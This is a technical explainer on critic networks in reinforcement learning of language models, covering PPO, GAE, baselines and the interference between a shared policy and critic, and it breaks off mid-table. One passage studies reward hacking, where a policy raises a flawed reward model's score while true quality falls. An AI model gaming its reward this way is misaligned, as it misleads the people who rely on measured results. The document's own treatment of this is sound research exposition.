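# Shared and separate critic networks in reinforcement learning of language models

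## How a critic is used when a language model is trained by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model generates answers to prompts, a scorer rates them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Developers use RL in two main settings. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. In the newer setting, RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem or running tests on generated code.

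One score for a long answer gives little information about which parts of the answer earned it. Many RL algorithms therefore train a critic alongside the language model. The critic predicts from an unfinished answer how much reward the finished one will get. It can be a small output layer attached to the language model or a second network of similar size, and some popular algorithms don't use one. The choice affects how much memory and computation training needs. It may also affect what the language model learns, because training a critic that shares weights with the language model changes the language model too.

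### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to text in the usual way. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The next state is the old text with the new token at the end, so all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling. A rollout is one complete answer, which ends with a special end token or at a length limit.

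The reward $r_t$ is usually zero at every token but the last, which carries the score of the whole answer. RLHF adds a second ingredient. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the common arrangement: the reward model's score goes on the last token, and every token also incurs a KL penalty,

$$-\beta\,\big(\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before RL and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to language models, gives two reasons for it. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge. A critic in such a run has to predict the final score minus the penalties still to come. Many training runs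 for mathematical reasoning now switch the penalty off, according to Lambert, and there the critic predicts the score alone.

The return is the total reward from a given point to the end of the rollout:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T .$$

General RL multiplies later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Language-model training almost always sets $\gamma = 1$, because the score rates the whole answer and there is no good reason to count it less for early tokens. The formulas below omit $\gamma$.

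The value of a state is the expected return if the current policy writes the rest, $V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t]$. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the policy completes a half-written proof correctly 40% of the time, the value of that half-written proof is 0.4. A critic $V_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, approximates this value because it can't be observed directly. The difference between the critic's estimate and the true value is the value error.

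### Policy gradient, baseline and advantage

Most RL for language models rests on the policy gradient, an estimate of how a small change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ would change the expected reward:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled token more likely. The multiplier $\hat{A}_t$ sets how far to go in that direction, and a negative multiplier makes the token less likely. The simplest multiplier is the return, which gives the right gradient on average but is very noisy. On a prompt where nine answers in ten are right, a reward of 1 for each right answer would push up the probability of every token in nearly every answer, and it would take many samples to find out which tokens mattered.

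Subtracting a baseline $b(s_t)$ from the return reduces this noise. It does not change the average gradient as long as the baseline does not depend on the token sampled at step $t$. Because token probabilities always sum to 1, the baseline's contributions to the gradient average to zero over the tokens the policy could sample.

A natural baseline is the value of the state, and the result is then an estimate of the advantage,

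$$A_t = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t, a_t] - V^{\pi}(s_t),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t, a_t]$ is the expected return once the policy has chosen token $a_t$. The advantage is positive when the token did better than the policy's average choice at that point. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that it gives almost the lowest noise of any multiplier, if one could know it exactly. Text has a convenient property here. Appending a token is deterministic, so the expected return after choosing $a_t$ is $r_t + V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})$, and the true advantage of a token in the middle of an answer, where $r_t = 0$, is just the change in value from before the token to after it.

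Some methods compute the baseline without a critic. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) sample several answers to each prompt and use average rewards as the baseline. A critic can be used to compute a separate advantage for each token, but these methods compute one advantage per answer and apply it to all the answer's tokens, in effect treating the whole answer as a single action.

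### One step of PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the standard algorithm with a critic. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and video games, and researchers later adopted it for RLHF with few changes.

At the start of a training step, the current policy, called $\pi_{\text{old}}$ from here on, generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the training program stores the probability of every sampled token. The reward model or the checking program scores each answer, and the training program subtracts KL penalties if the run uses them. The critic then predicts a value at every position of every answer. This takes a single pass over the text because a transformer, the type of network used in current language models, computes an internal state for each position.

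From the rewards and the predictions the program computes advantages, usually by generalized advantage estimation (GAE). GAE starts from the one-step surprises

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with the value after the last token set to zero, and adds them up with decreasing weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of bootstrapping, which is how far the critic's later predictions replace the reward that actually arrived. At $\lambda = 0$, only the first term of the sum remains, and the advantage is the change in the critic's prediction plus any immediate reward. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $\hat{A}_t = G_t - V(s_t)$, the actual return minus a baseline. As Schulman and colleagues describe in their GAE paper, the gradient at $\lambda =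 1$ is right on average however bad the critic is, but noisy. Lower settings reduce the noise but introduce a systematic error whenever the critic is inaccurate. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models. Even this value relies heavily on the critic. Since $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006, a token a hundred positions before the end receives almost none of its signal directly from the final reward.

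The program then updates the policy by maximizing the clipped objective

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over all tokens in the batch, $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token with a positive advantage had an old probability of 0.10, raising its probability improves the objective only until the probability reaches 0.12. With a negative advantage, lowering the probability stops helping at 0.08. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps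 the full gradient, so the optimizer can correct the mistake. In the original tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without clipping or any other restraint, the score was −0.39.

Clipping has an effect only when the program takes more than one gradient step on a batch, because the ratio is exactly 1 at the first step. Lambert reports that language-model runs often take a single step per batch, in which case clipping has no effect, although DAPO, a well-known recipe, takes sixteen.

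Last, the critic learns from the same batch by minimizing the squared error

$$L^{\text{VF}}(\phi) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2\Big].$$

The target $V_t^{\text{targ}}$ is either the return that followed or, with GAE, the advantage plus the critic's earlier prediction. Some implementations also clip the change in the critic's predictions on each batch. Others replace the squared error with a different loss. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), a Mistral AI study with right-or-wrong rewards, trains the critic as a classifier that outputs a probability of success, and reports a small improvement in early experiments.

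The policy update treats the advantages as constants and does not differentiate through them, so the policy's objective never adjusts the critic to produce more favorable advantages. A separate critic therefore affects the policy only through the advantages. If the critic shares trainable layers with the policy, the two also affect each other through those layers, because both losses update them.

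### A worked example

For example, suppose a checker marks a three-token answer correct, so the final reward is 1, and there is no KL penalty. The critic predicts 0.4 before the first token, 0.5 before the second and 0.9 before the third.

| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage at $\lambda = 1$ | Advantage at $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
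| 3 | 0.9 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the first token gets the most credit because the outcome was least certain when the policy wrote it. With $\lambda = 0$, most of the credit goes to the second token, where the prediction jumped. If the jump is real, this is much better information, because the second token nearly determined the outcome. But if the critic was too optimistic and the true value before the third token was 0.6, the second token deserved an advantage of only 0.1, and $\lambda = 0$ gives it 0.4 in this rollout and in every other one that passes through the same text. With $\lambda = 1$, its advantage stays at 0.5 whatever the critic predicts one token later. A critic-free method would give every token the same advantage. If the other answers to the prompt had an average reward of 0.4, RLOO would give each of the three tokens 0.6.

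The example also shows why the value loss is a poor measure of value error. The squared errors against the actual return are 0.36, 0.25 and 0.01. But if the policy succeeds on 40% of its attempts at this prompt, the prediction of 0.4 was exactly right. Over many rollouts, a perfect critic would still have an average squared error of 0.24 at that point (0.36 for the 40% that succeed and 0.16 for the rest), because the return depends on tokens the policy has not yet sampled.

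### Where the critic's parameters can sit

In a transformer language model, a stack of layers called the trunk turns text into an internal state at each position, and an output layer turns that state into token probabilities. A critic also needs a trunk, but its output layer is a small one, called the value head, that turns the state into a single number. Designs differ in whether the critic shares the language model's trunk or has its own, and in which parameters the value loss is allowed to change.

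| Design | What the value loss trains | What shapes the critic's internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Value head on a fully trained trunk | The head and the policy's whole trunk | Both losses |
| One frozen trunk, separate adapters | The head and the critic's adapter | Pretraining, then the value loss |
| Value head with a stopped gradient | The head only | The policy's training alone |
| Separate network | A whole second network | Its starting weights, then the value loss |
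| No critic | Nothing | – |

Only the first row is a shared critic in the sense used from here on: its value loss trains parameters that the policy also uses. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) contains a typical specification of PPO in this form, with one set of parameters for the language model and its value head, one loss that adds the value error to the policy term with a fixed weight, and one optimizer step for both. PPO was partly a response to the demand for such designs. In the PPO paper Schulman and colleagues list as a drawback of its predecessor, trust region policy optimization, that it did not work with parameter sharing, and they note that sharing makes a combined objective necessary:

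$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) - c_1 L^{\text{VF}}(\theta) + c_2 S .$$

$S$ is an optional bonus for randomness in the policy's choices, and $c_1$ sets how strongly the value loss affects the layers that the policy and critic share. With a separate critic, $c_1$ is irrelevant, as it was in the PPO paper's robotics experiments. The clip applies only to the policy term, so when layers are shared, nothing in the value term limits how far its gradient moves the token probabilities.

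Adapters let the policy and the critic share one trunk without training it. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes a large weight matrix and adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices, which are the only weights trained. A program can load the trunk once and apply one adapter to run the policy and another to run the critic, so the value loss doesn't change any weights the policy uses.

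Stopping the gradient between the value head and the policy takes even less compute. The value head takes the policy's internal state as a fixed input, and the value loss adjusts only the head. As with a separate network, the value loss doesn't change the policy, but the critic is limited to the information a small head can extract from the policy's internal state. The head must also adapt as that state changes with every policy update.

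RLHF has traditionally used a separate critic network. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used a separate transformer for the critic, as large as the policy, so that value updates early in training would not damage the pretrained policy. The critic started from the reward model's weights, which already included an output for scoring answers, so it only had to learn to score them before they were complete. In preliminary runs for *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a test bed that simulates human feedback, starting the critic from the reward model led to much higher reward than starting it from the supervised model, which is the language model before RL. Runs with verifiable rewards usually have no reward model to copy. Venkatraman and colleagues started from a copy of the policy with a random value head and trained the critic for 20 updates before they let the policy change. Their critics could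 also read material that the policy never saw, such as the reference solution to the problem, which is easy to arrange when the critic processes the text separately.

Yang and colleagues find that most recent work uses methods without a critic, though some researchers argue that critics help on long tasks. Lambert writes that leaving the critic out saves the memory another large model would take and avoids the problem of training a value function on top of a language model, for which researchers have not settled on good practice.

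### Three questions that need separate answers

Whether to share a network is really three questions, and an experiment that answers one of them may leave the others open.

When the policy and critic share a trunk, gradients from the value loss update parameters that the policy also uses, which may make the policy worse. This harm is called interference. A clean test would hold the advantages fixed and vary only whether the value loss reaches the policy's trunk. If the policy is worse when it does, interference is the cause.

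Sharing a trunk with the policy could raise or lower the critic's value error. It gives the critic the policy's representation of the text, but the same parameters must then serve both. Measuring the error requires comparing the critic's predictions with the average return over many sampled continuations, because a single return is too noisy. The error's effect on the policy depends on $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is near 1, a bad critic mostly adds noise, while at lower values it pushes the policy in wrong directions.

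Sharing might affect reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure does not. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that under strong optimization, the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences. A critic learns to predict the measured reward, including its flaws, so low value error does not protect against reward hacking. An accurate critic might even speed up the exploitation of a flawed reward model, which would look like success in a comparison that reports only the measured reward.

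## What theory predicts when policy and critic share a network

When the value head sits on the policy's own trunk, the optimizer minimizes a single loss with two parts:

$$L(\theta) = L_\pi(\theta) + c_V L_V(\theta).$$

$L_\pi$ is PPO's clipped objective with its sign reversed, because optimizers minimize. $L_V$ is the critic's squared error, and $c_V$ is the weight that Schulman and colleagues write as $c_1$ in the PPO paper. The layer that outputs token probabilities gets a gradient only from $L_\pi$, and the value head gets one only from $L_V$. The trunk feeds both, so its parameters $\theta_s$ receive the sum:

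$$\nabla_{\theta_s} L = \nabla_{\theta_s} L_\pi + c_V \nabla_{\theta_s} L_V .$$

Let $d_\pi = -\nabla_{\theta_s} L_\pi$ and $d_V = -\nabla_{\theta_s} L_V$ be the directions in which each loss alone would move the trunk. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the trunk by $\eta\,(d_\pi + c_V d_V)$, and this movement changes the policy loss by about

$$\Delta L_\pi \approx -\eta\,\big(\|d_\pi\|^2 + c_V\, d_\pi \cdot d_V\big).$$

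The first term always improves the policy. The sign of the second depends on the angle $\varphi$ between the two directions, through

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{d_\pi \cdot d_V}{\|d_\pi\|\,\|d_V\|} .$$

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. When $\cos\varphi$ is negative, the trunk's step makes the policy worse if $c_V$ exceeds $\|d_\pi\| / (\|d_V\|\,|\cos\varphi|)$.

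Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between two gradients does no harm by itself, because their sum is still the right direction for the sum of the two losses. They expect trouble when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the curvature is high, meaning that the gradients change quickly along the step. The optimizer then overestimates the gain on the dominant task and underestimates the damage to the other. In ordinary multi-task learning both tasks matter, but the critic is only a tool for training the policy, so a step can be right for the summed loss and still be bad for the policy.

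### A worked example of gradient conflict

In a made-up example, a shared trunk has two parameters. On some batch, the policy loss alone would move them by (1, 0) and the value loss alone by (−3, 4). The cosine between these updates is −0.6. With $c_V = 0.1$, the trunk moves by (1, 0) + 0.1 × (−3, 4) = (0.7, 0.4). The policy keeps 70% of the progress it would have made, and the second parameter moves by 0.4, although the policy loss alone would have left it unchanged.

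If every reward is multiplied by ten, the policy's part of the step stays at (1, 0) in the many implementations that normalize advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The value loss is not normalized this way. A new value head predicts values near zero, so its error is roughly the whole return. That error grows tenfold, and so does the value gradient, to (−30, 40). The step becomes (1, 0) + (−3, 4) = (−2, 4), which works against the policy even though the larger rewards rank answers exactly as before. Without normalization, the policy's part would also grow tenfold, and the step would be (7, 4), in the original direction.

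Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't fix this. It divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's gradient size, so the overall scale of the loss hardly matters. But Adam applies this scaling to the summed gradient, so it can't restore the policy's share when the value loss's gradient is much larger.

The example understates what large rewards can do later in training. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, a training recipe for separate critics, work out the value gradient at the point where it enters the trunk. For a linear value head with weights $w$, internal state $h_t$, prediction $V_t = w^\top h_t$ and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(V_t - R)^2$,

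$$\nabla_{h_t} = (V_t - R)\, w .$$

The gradient that the value loss sends into the trunk is the critic's error times the value head's weights. A new head whose weights start near zero barely disturbs the trunk at first, but the disturbance grows as the head learns. Suppose the rewards are multiplied by ten, and the critic learns to predict the larger returns by making the head's weights ten times larger. The error and the weights are then both ten times as large as under the original rewards, so the gradient is a hundred times as large. Even a perfect critic has some error on individual returns, so every batch sends some noise from the value loss into the trunk.

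The theory does not determine the sign of the cosine. Two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the typical cosine may be close to zero. If the value loss in the example moved the trunk by (0, 5) with the tenfold rewards, the total step would be (1, 5). To first order, the policy would still make its full progress, but the approximation above leaves out the effects of the large perpendicular move. The cosine may also be positive, and then the value loss helps. Measurements are needed to show how often language-model training meets the conditions for harm.

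### Why PPO's clipping does not stop the drift

Once PPO clips a token, the token contributes no policy gradient, but the value loss at that position still does contribute a gradient. If every token in a batch were clipped, the trunk in the example would still move by (−0.3, 0.4), or by (−3, 4) with the larger rewards. A clipped token's policy gradient returns only when its ratio is back inside the clipping range, so if the value gradient pushes the ratio further out, that token's policy gradient does not oppose the change.

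This weakness exists even without a critic in the network. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, consider a sample whose ratio $\rho_t$ is already past the limit, so that its own gradient is zero. They prove that a small enough step on the whole objective $\hat{L}$ still pushes the ratio further out whenever

$$\langle \nabla \hat{L}, \nabla \rho_t \rangle\, \hat{A}_t > 0 ,$$

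that is, whenever the gradients of the other samples happen to point that way. On their benchmark tasks this held for 25% to 45% of samples, and on almost all tasks some ratios went above 4 when the limit was 1.2. The proof needs only the inner product, so it also applies when $\nabla \hat{L}$ includes a value term. Sharing a trunk adds one more source of gradient that can carry a ratio past its limit.

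The ratio also covers only the sampled token. Wang and colleagues prove that with three or more possible actions, the KL divergence between the old and new policies can be infinite while the sampled action's ratio stays within the clip range. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step, and a value gradient can shift probability among all of them. The clip never acts in runs that take one gradient step per batch.

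Some implementations clip the critic's predictions, which partly limits how much the critic's updates can change the policy. Once a prediction has moved toward its target by the allowed amount, its gradient is zero until the next batch. But clipping limits only the change in predicted value, not how far the token probabilities move in the process.

Most training programs also clip gradients, shrinking the whole gradient when its length exceeds a threshold. In Shen and colleagues' separate critic for a 35-billion-parameter model, the new value head had only 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient length during the first ten updates. When the head's gradient triggered clipping, the trunk's much smaller gradient shrank too, so they raised the critic's threshold from 1 to 10 to reduce this effect. In a shared network with one threshold for all parameters, a large value-head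 gradient would also shrink the policy's gradient, even if the two losses did not conflict.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

A KL penalty holds the policy near a reference, but how it does so depends on where the penalty enters the calculation. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares the two usual placements.

In RLHF with PPO, the KL penalty is part of the reward. The training program computes it when scoring the rollouts and treats it as a constant, so it affects the policy only through the advantages. If the value loss has made some tokens much more likely than they are under the reference model, those tokens earn a lower reward in the next batch, and the policy gradient pushes their probabilities back down. This correction is late because the penalty stays fixed during the gradient steps on the current batch. Clipped tokens get no correction, since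 their policy gradient is zero. When $\lambda < 1$, the correction also depends partly on the critic's predictions.

A KL penalty in the loss has its own gradient at every step, which can conflict with the value gradient in the shared trunk, even on tokens that PPO has clipped. Shah and colleagues show that this depends on how the KL divergence is estimated. The simplest estimate is the log ratio of the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give the sampled token. When this estimate is placed in the loss and the samples come from the current policy, its gradient averages zero, so it only adds noise. The estimate that GRPO made popular does pull the policy toward the reference model, but its gradient differs from that of the KL divergence. When the simple log ratio is placed in the reward instead, it gives the correct gradient on average.

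Both versions of the KL penalty restrain useful movement as well as harmful movement. Suppose the two losses keep pulling the example's trunk by (−2, 4), and a penalty in the loss pulls it back toward the starting point with a strength of $\beta$ times the distance. The trunk settles at (−2/$\beta$, 4/$\beta$). A stronger penalty shrinks the drift but doesn't correct its direction, and it would shrink a useful policy update by the same factor. The penalty also exerts no pull at the starting point, so it can't prevent the first step away.

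### Reasons to share and reasons to separate

The main argument for sharing is that each objective can train features that help the other (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020, *Phasic Policy Gradient*). For example, a trunk that predicts whether a half-written proof will succeed has to represent whether the argument still holds, and the policy could use the same information to decide whether to continue or go back. Sharing also saves compute and memory, because one pass through the trunk gives both the token probabilities and the value, and there is no second network to store or train.

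The argument that a shared network learns better features is probably weaker for language models than for the game-playing networks it came from. Those networks learn to interpret images from scratch, so any extra training signal may help. A language model already has rich features from pretraining, and so does a separate critic that starts as a copy of it.

One argument against sharing is that the policy and critic objectives call for different training, partly because they differ in noise. Aitchison and Sweetser (2022), in *DNA*, illustrate the problem by fitting a sine and a cosine from noisy data, using either one network with two outputs or two separate networks with the same total number of parameters. As they increased the noise in the first curve's data, the shared network eventually got worse at fitting the second curve, while the separate networks did not. In their Atari runs, the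 policy gradient's noise-to-signal ratio was about 12.6 times the value gradient's. Policy training can therefore also interfere with the critic, and sharing may raise the value error even where the policy seems unharmed.

The two objectives also differ in how much training they can use. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a shared network ties both to the same batch size and number of passes over the data. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a value function tolerates many more passes than a policy does. Developers of separate critics for language models use different training settings for the critic and the policy. Shen and colleagues give the critic five times the policy's learning rate and train it for two passes over each batch, compared with one for the policy. *T1* (2026), a recipe for agents that work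 in a computer terminal, uses a critic learning rate fifteen times the policy's.

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that one representation generally can't be optimal for both the policy and the critic. In their example, an inspector on an assembly line accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. The policy requires only information about whether the current part is good, while the critic has to predict the remaining reward, which depends on how many parts are left. But they define the optimal representation as the most compressed one that is sufficient for its task. A large shared trunk has room for both kinds of information, so the argument doesn't show that sharing must hurt a large language model's performance.

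Their point about overfitting may apply better to language models. They prove an upper bound on the gap between a policy's performance on its training levels and on new ones, and the bound grows with how much information the policy's representation carries about which level it is in. Values differ between levels, so learning to predict them can encourage the network to recognize levels. In language-model training, success rates differ between prompts, so training the critic repeatedly on the same prompts could encourage the shared trunk to memorize them. This is an extrapolation, and the size of the effect in a pretrained model is unknown.

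### Remedies and what each gives up

The table applies several remedies to the example with tenfold rewards.

| Remedy | Movement of the parameters the policy uses |
|---|---|
| None | (−2, 4) |
| $c_V$ cut from 0.1 to 0.01 | (0.7, 0.4) |
| Value targets divided by ten | (0.7, 0.4) |
| Conflicting components projected out | (0.64, 4.48) |
| Value gradient stopped before the trunk | (1, 0) |
| Separate adapters | (1, 0) |
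| Separate training phases | (1, 0), then a value step under a KL penalty |

Lowering $c_V$ is the simplest change, but the trunk then learns less about values. As $c_V$ approaches zero, the critic becomes a value head on a trunk that only the policy loss trains. A fixed $c_V$ also can't suit a whole run, because the value gradient changes as the critic's errors shrink and its head weights grow. Training the critic before the policy starts to change reduces the critic's early errors, but in a shared network this warm-up would alter the policy unless the trunk stays frozen.

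Scaling the value targets deals directly with the size of the rewards. The critic learns to predict the return divided by a constant, and the program multiplies its predictions by the same constant before computing advantages. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this in a shared network with rewards of 10 and $c_V = 0.1$. Scaling returns the example to (0.7, 0.4) but leaves the cosine at −0.6. Scaling is easy when the largest possible reward is known in advance. If a reward model's scores drift upward, the developer has to estimate the scale during the run, and each new estimate changes the critic's targets.

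Yu and colleagues' remedy changes the direction of conflicting gradients by removing from each the component that points against the other. The policy's (1, 0) becomes (0.64, 0.48), the weighted value step of (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and the trunk moves by their sum, (0.64, 4.48). The policy makes progress again, but the sideways movement grows from 4 to 4.48 because projection limits only the conflicting part of each gradient. The method also gives the two losses equal priority, so it removes part of the policy's gradient to protect the critic. It needs the two gradients separately, which normally takes a second backward pass through the trunk.

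Stopping the value gradient before it reaches the trunk removes the interference and keeps the single forward pass. *ADAPT* (2026), a navigation system that works from sound and depth readings, uses this design on the grounds that interference is a particular risk while the critic is still adapting to the scale of the returns. However, the value loss then no longer trains the trunk, so the design loses the feature sharing that motivated a common trunk.

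Separate adapters give the critic more trainable parameters than a small head does. Liang and colleagues describe Hydra-PPO as using one adapter for the policy and another for the critic on a frozen trunk, while a variant called J-Hydra trains one adapter for both, which brings back the risk of interference. With two adapters, the policy and critic share only the pretrained trunk, and each can change the trunk's output only as far as its adapter allows. This mostly saves memory, because the trunk still has to run once for each adapter.

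Training in separate phases is meant to keep the useful part of sharing. In Cobbe and colleagues' single-network version, the value gradient doesn't reach the trunk while the policy trains. After several policy updates, an auxiliary phase begins, in which the value loss trains the whole network on the stored data and a KL penalty holds the token probabilities close to what they were just before the phase. The penalty has a narrower purpose here than in ordinary RLHF, because any change to the policy during this phase is unwanted. The disadvantages are that there are several more settings to tune and that the trunk learns about values only during auxiliary phases, partly from data that older versions of the policy produced. Moon and colleagues' variant also delays the critic's training until the auxiliary phase, so the critic's estimates lag behind an improving policy.

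### Two routes of harm

All these remedies address the harm a critic can do to a policy by changing parameters they share. A critic with wrong values can also misdirect the policy through the advantage, whether or not they share parameters. A separate network eliminates the first problem but not the second. Garcin and colleagues find that even a critic with its own parameters and optimizer influences which data the policy later collects.

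The routes also interact. Noise from the policy gradient can make a shared critic less accurate, which worsens the advantages. Stopping the value gradient protects the trunk but may leave the critic with poorer features, which also worsens the advantages. A comparison that only switches the value gradient on and off therefore changes both routes at once. If the policy improves when the gradient is stopped, the reduction in interference helped more than any loss of critic accuracy hurt. If the policy gets worse, the value gradient may still have been causing harmful interference, but less than enough to cancel the benefit of better value estimates.

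## What theory predicts when the baseline is wrong or comes from sampled answers

The harm a wrong critic does through the advantages depends on whether its predictions serve only as a baseline or also replace part of the reward. Critic-free methods avoid the critic's errors, but their baselines also have errors because they come from small samples of answers.

### Why a bad baseline adds noise but not bias

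Let $b(s)$ be any baseline that does not depend on the token $a$ sampled in state $s$. Its contribution to the expected policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

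The proof does not require $b(s)$ to be close to the true value, so the average gradient is correct at $\lambda = 1$ even with an untrained critic.

The choice of baseline $b$ can greatly change the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of answering a question correctly, and currently succeeds half the time. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a right answer contributes $0.5(1-b)$ to the gradient estimate and a wrong one $0.5b$. These average 0.25 for every $b$. With $b = 0.5$, the true expected reward, both contributions are exactly 0.25, so there is no noise. With $b = 3$, they are −1 and 1.5, so a right answer pushes the policy away from right answers, and it takes 25 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient.

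The proof fails if the baseline contains information about the sampled token. In their GAE paper, Schulman and colleagues allow the baseline to depend on everything sampled before the token, which covers a critic that reads the prompt and the answer so far, but not a baseline computed from the finished answer. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, predict the baseline from the policy's internal states over a whole answer, so they use the states from one answer to set the baseline for another. The proof can also fail if a critic trains on a batch before predicting its values, because its predictions then depend on that batch's rewards.

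### How bootstrapping turns critic error into bias

When $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's later predictions replace part of the reward. These predictions depend on the sampled token, so the proof no longer covers them. Suppose the critic correctly values a state at 0.5, and the policy samples a token that leads to a state the critic values at 0.9. The policy actually succeeds from that new state only 20% of the time. At $\lambda = 1$, the token's advantage averages 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which is correct. At $\lambda = 0$, it is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, so the critic's error causes training to reinforce a bad token.

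Between these extremes, the result depends on how soon the critic's estimate becomes accurate. If the critic overestimates the value by 0.7 for $k$ tokens and is accurate after that, the later TD errors in the GAE sum average zero, except for one that averages −0.7 when the overestimate ends. The expected advantage is then $0.4 - 0.7\lambda^k$.

| $\lambda$ | Corrected after 1 token | After 10 tokens | After 100 tokens |
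|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 0.95 | −0.27 | −0.02 | +0.40 |
| 0.99 | −0.29 | −0.23 | +0.14 |
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

At the common setting of 0.95, an error that lasts 11 tokens or more gives the advantage the wrong sign. Errors could easily last that long in mathematical reasoning, where a critic may miss a wrong step until the final answer is implausible. More rollouts do not help, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. Schulman and colleagues warn that even with unlimited samples, bias can make an algorithm converge to a solution that is not a local optimum.

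Some critic errors do not bias the policy gradient. The value of the current state is a baseline at every $\lambda$, so errors in it add only noise. At $\lambda = 0$, an error in the next state's value also averages out if it is the same after every possible next token. The end token is an exception because the program sets the value after it to zero. A critic that overestimates values everywhere therefore gives the end token too low an advantage, which biases the policy against stopping.

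Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, found that bias did more harm than noise in an RLHF setting. When they trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the reward fell each time they lowered $\lambda$, from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. They argue that a pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its gradients are less noisy than those of a policy that starts from random weights, and bootstrapping helps less. They did not vary the critic's accuracy in this test, so a better critic might still make a lower $\lambda$ worthwhile.

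### Baselines from sampled rewards

Critic-free methods differ mainly in which rewards they average. Suppose the policy samples $G$ answers to a prompt, whose rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$ have mean $\bar{R}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The table applies five methods to four answers, one of them correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

| Method | Advantage of answer $i$ | Right answer | Each wrong answer |
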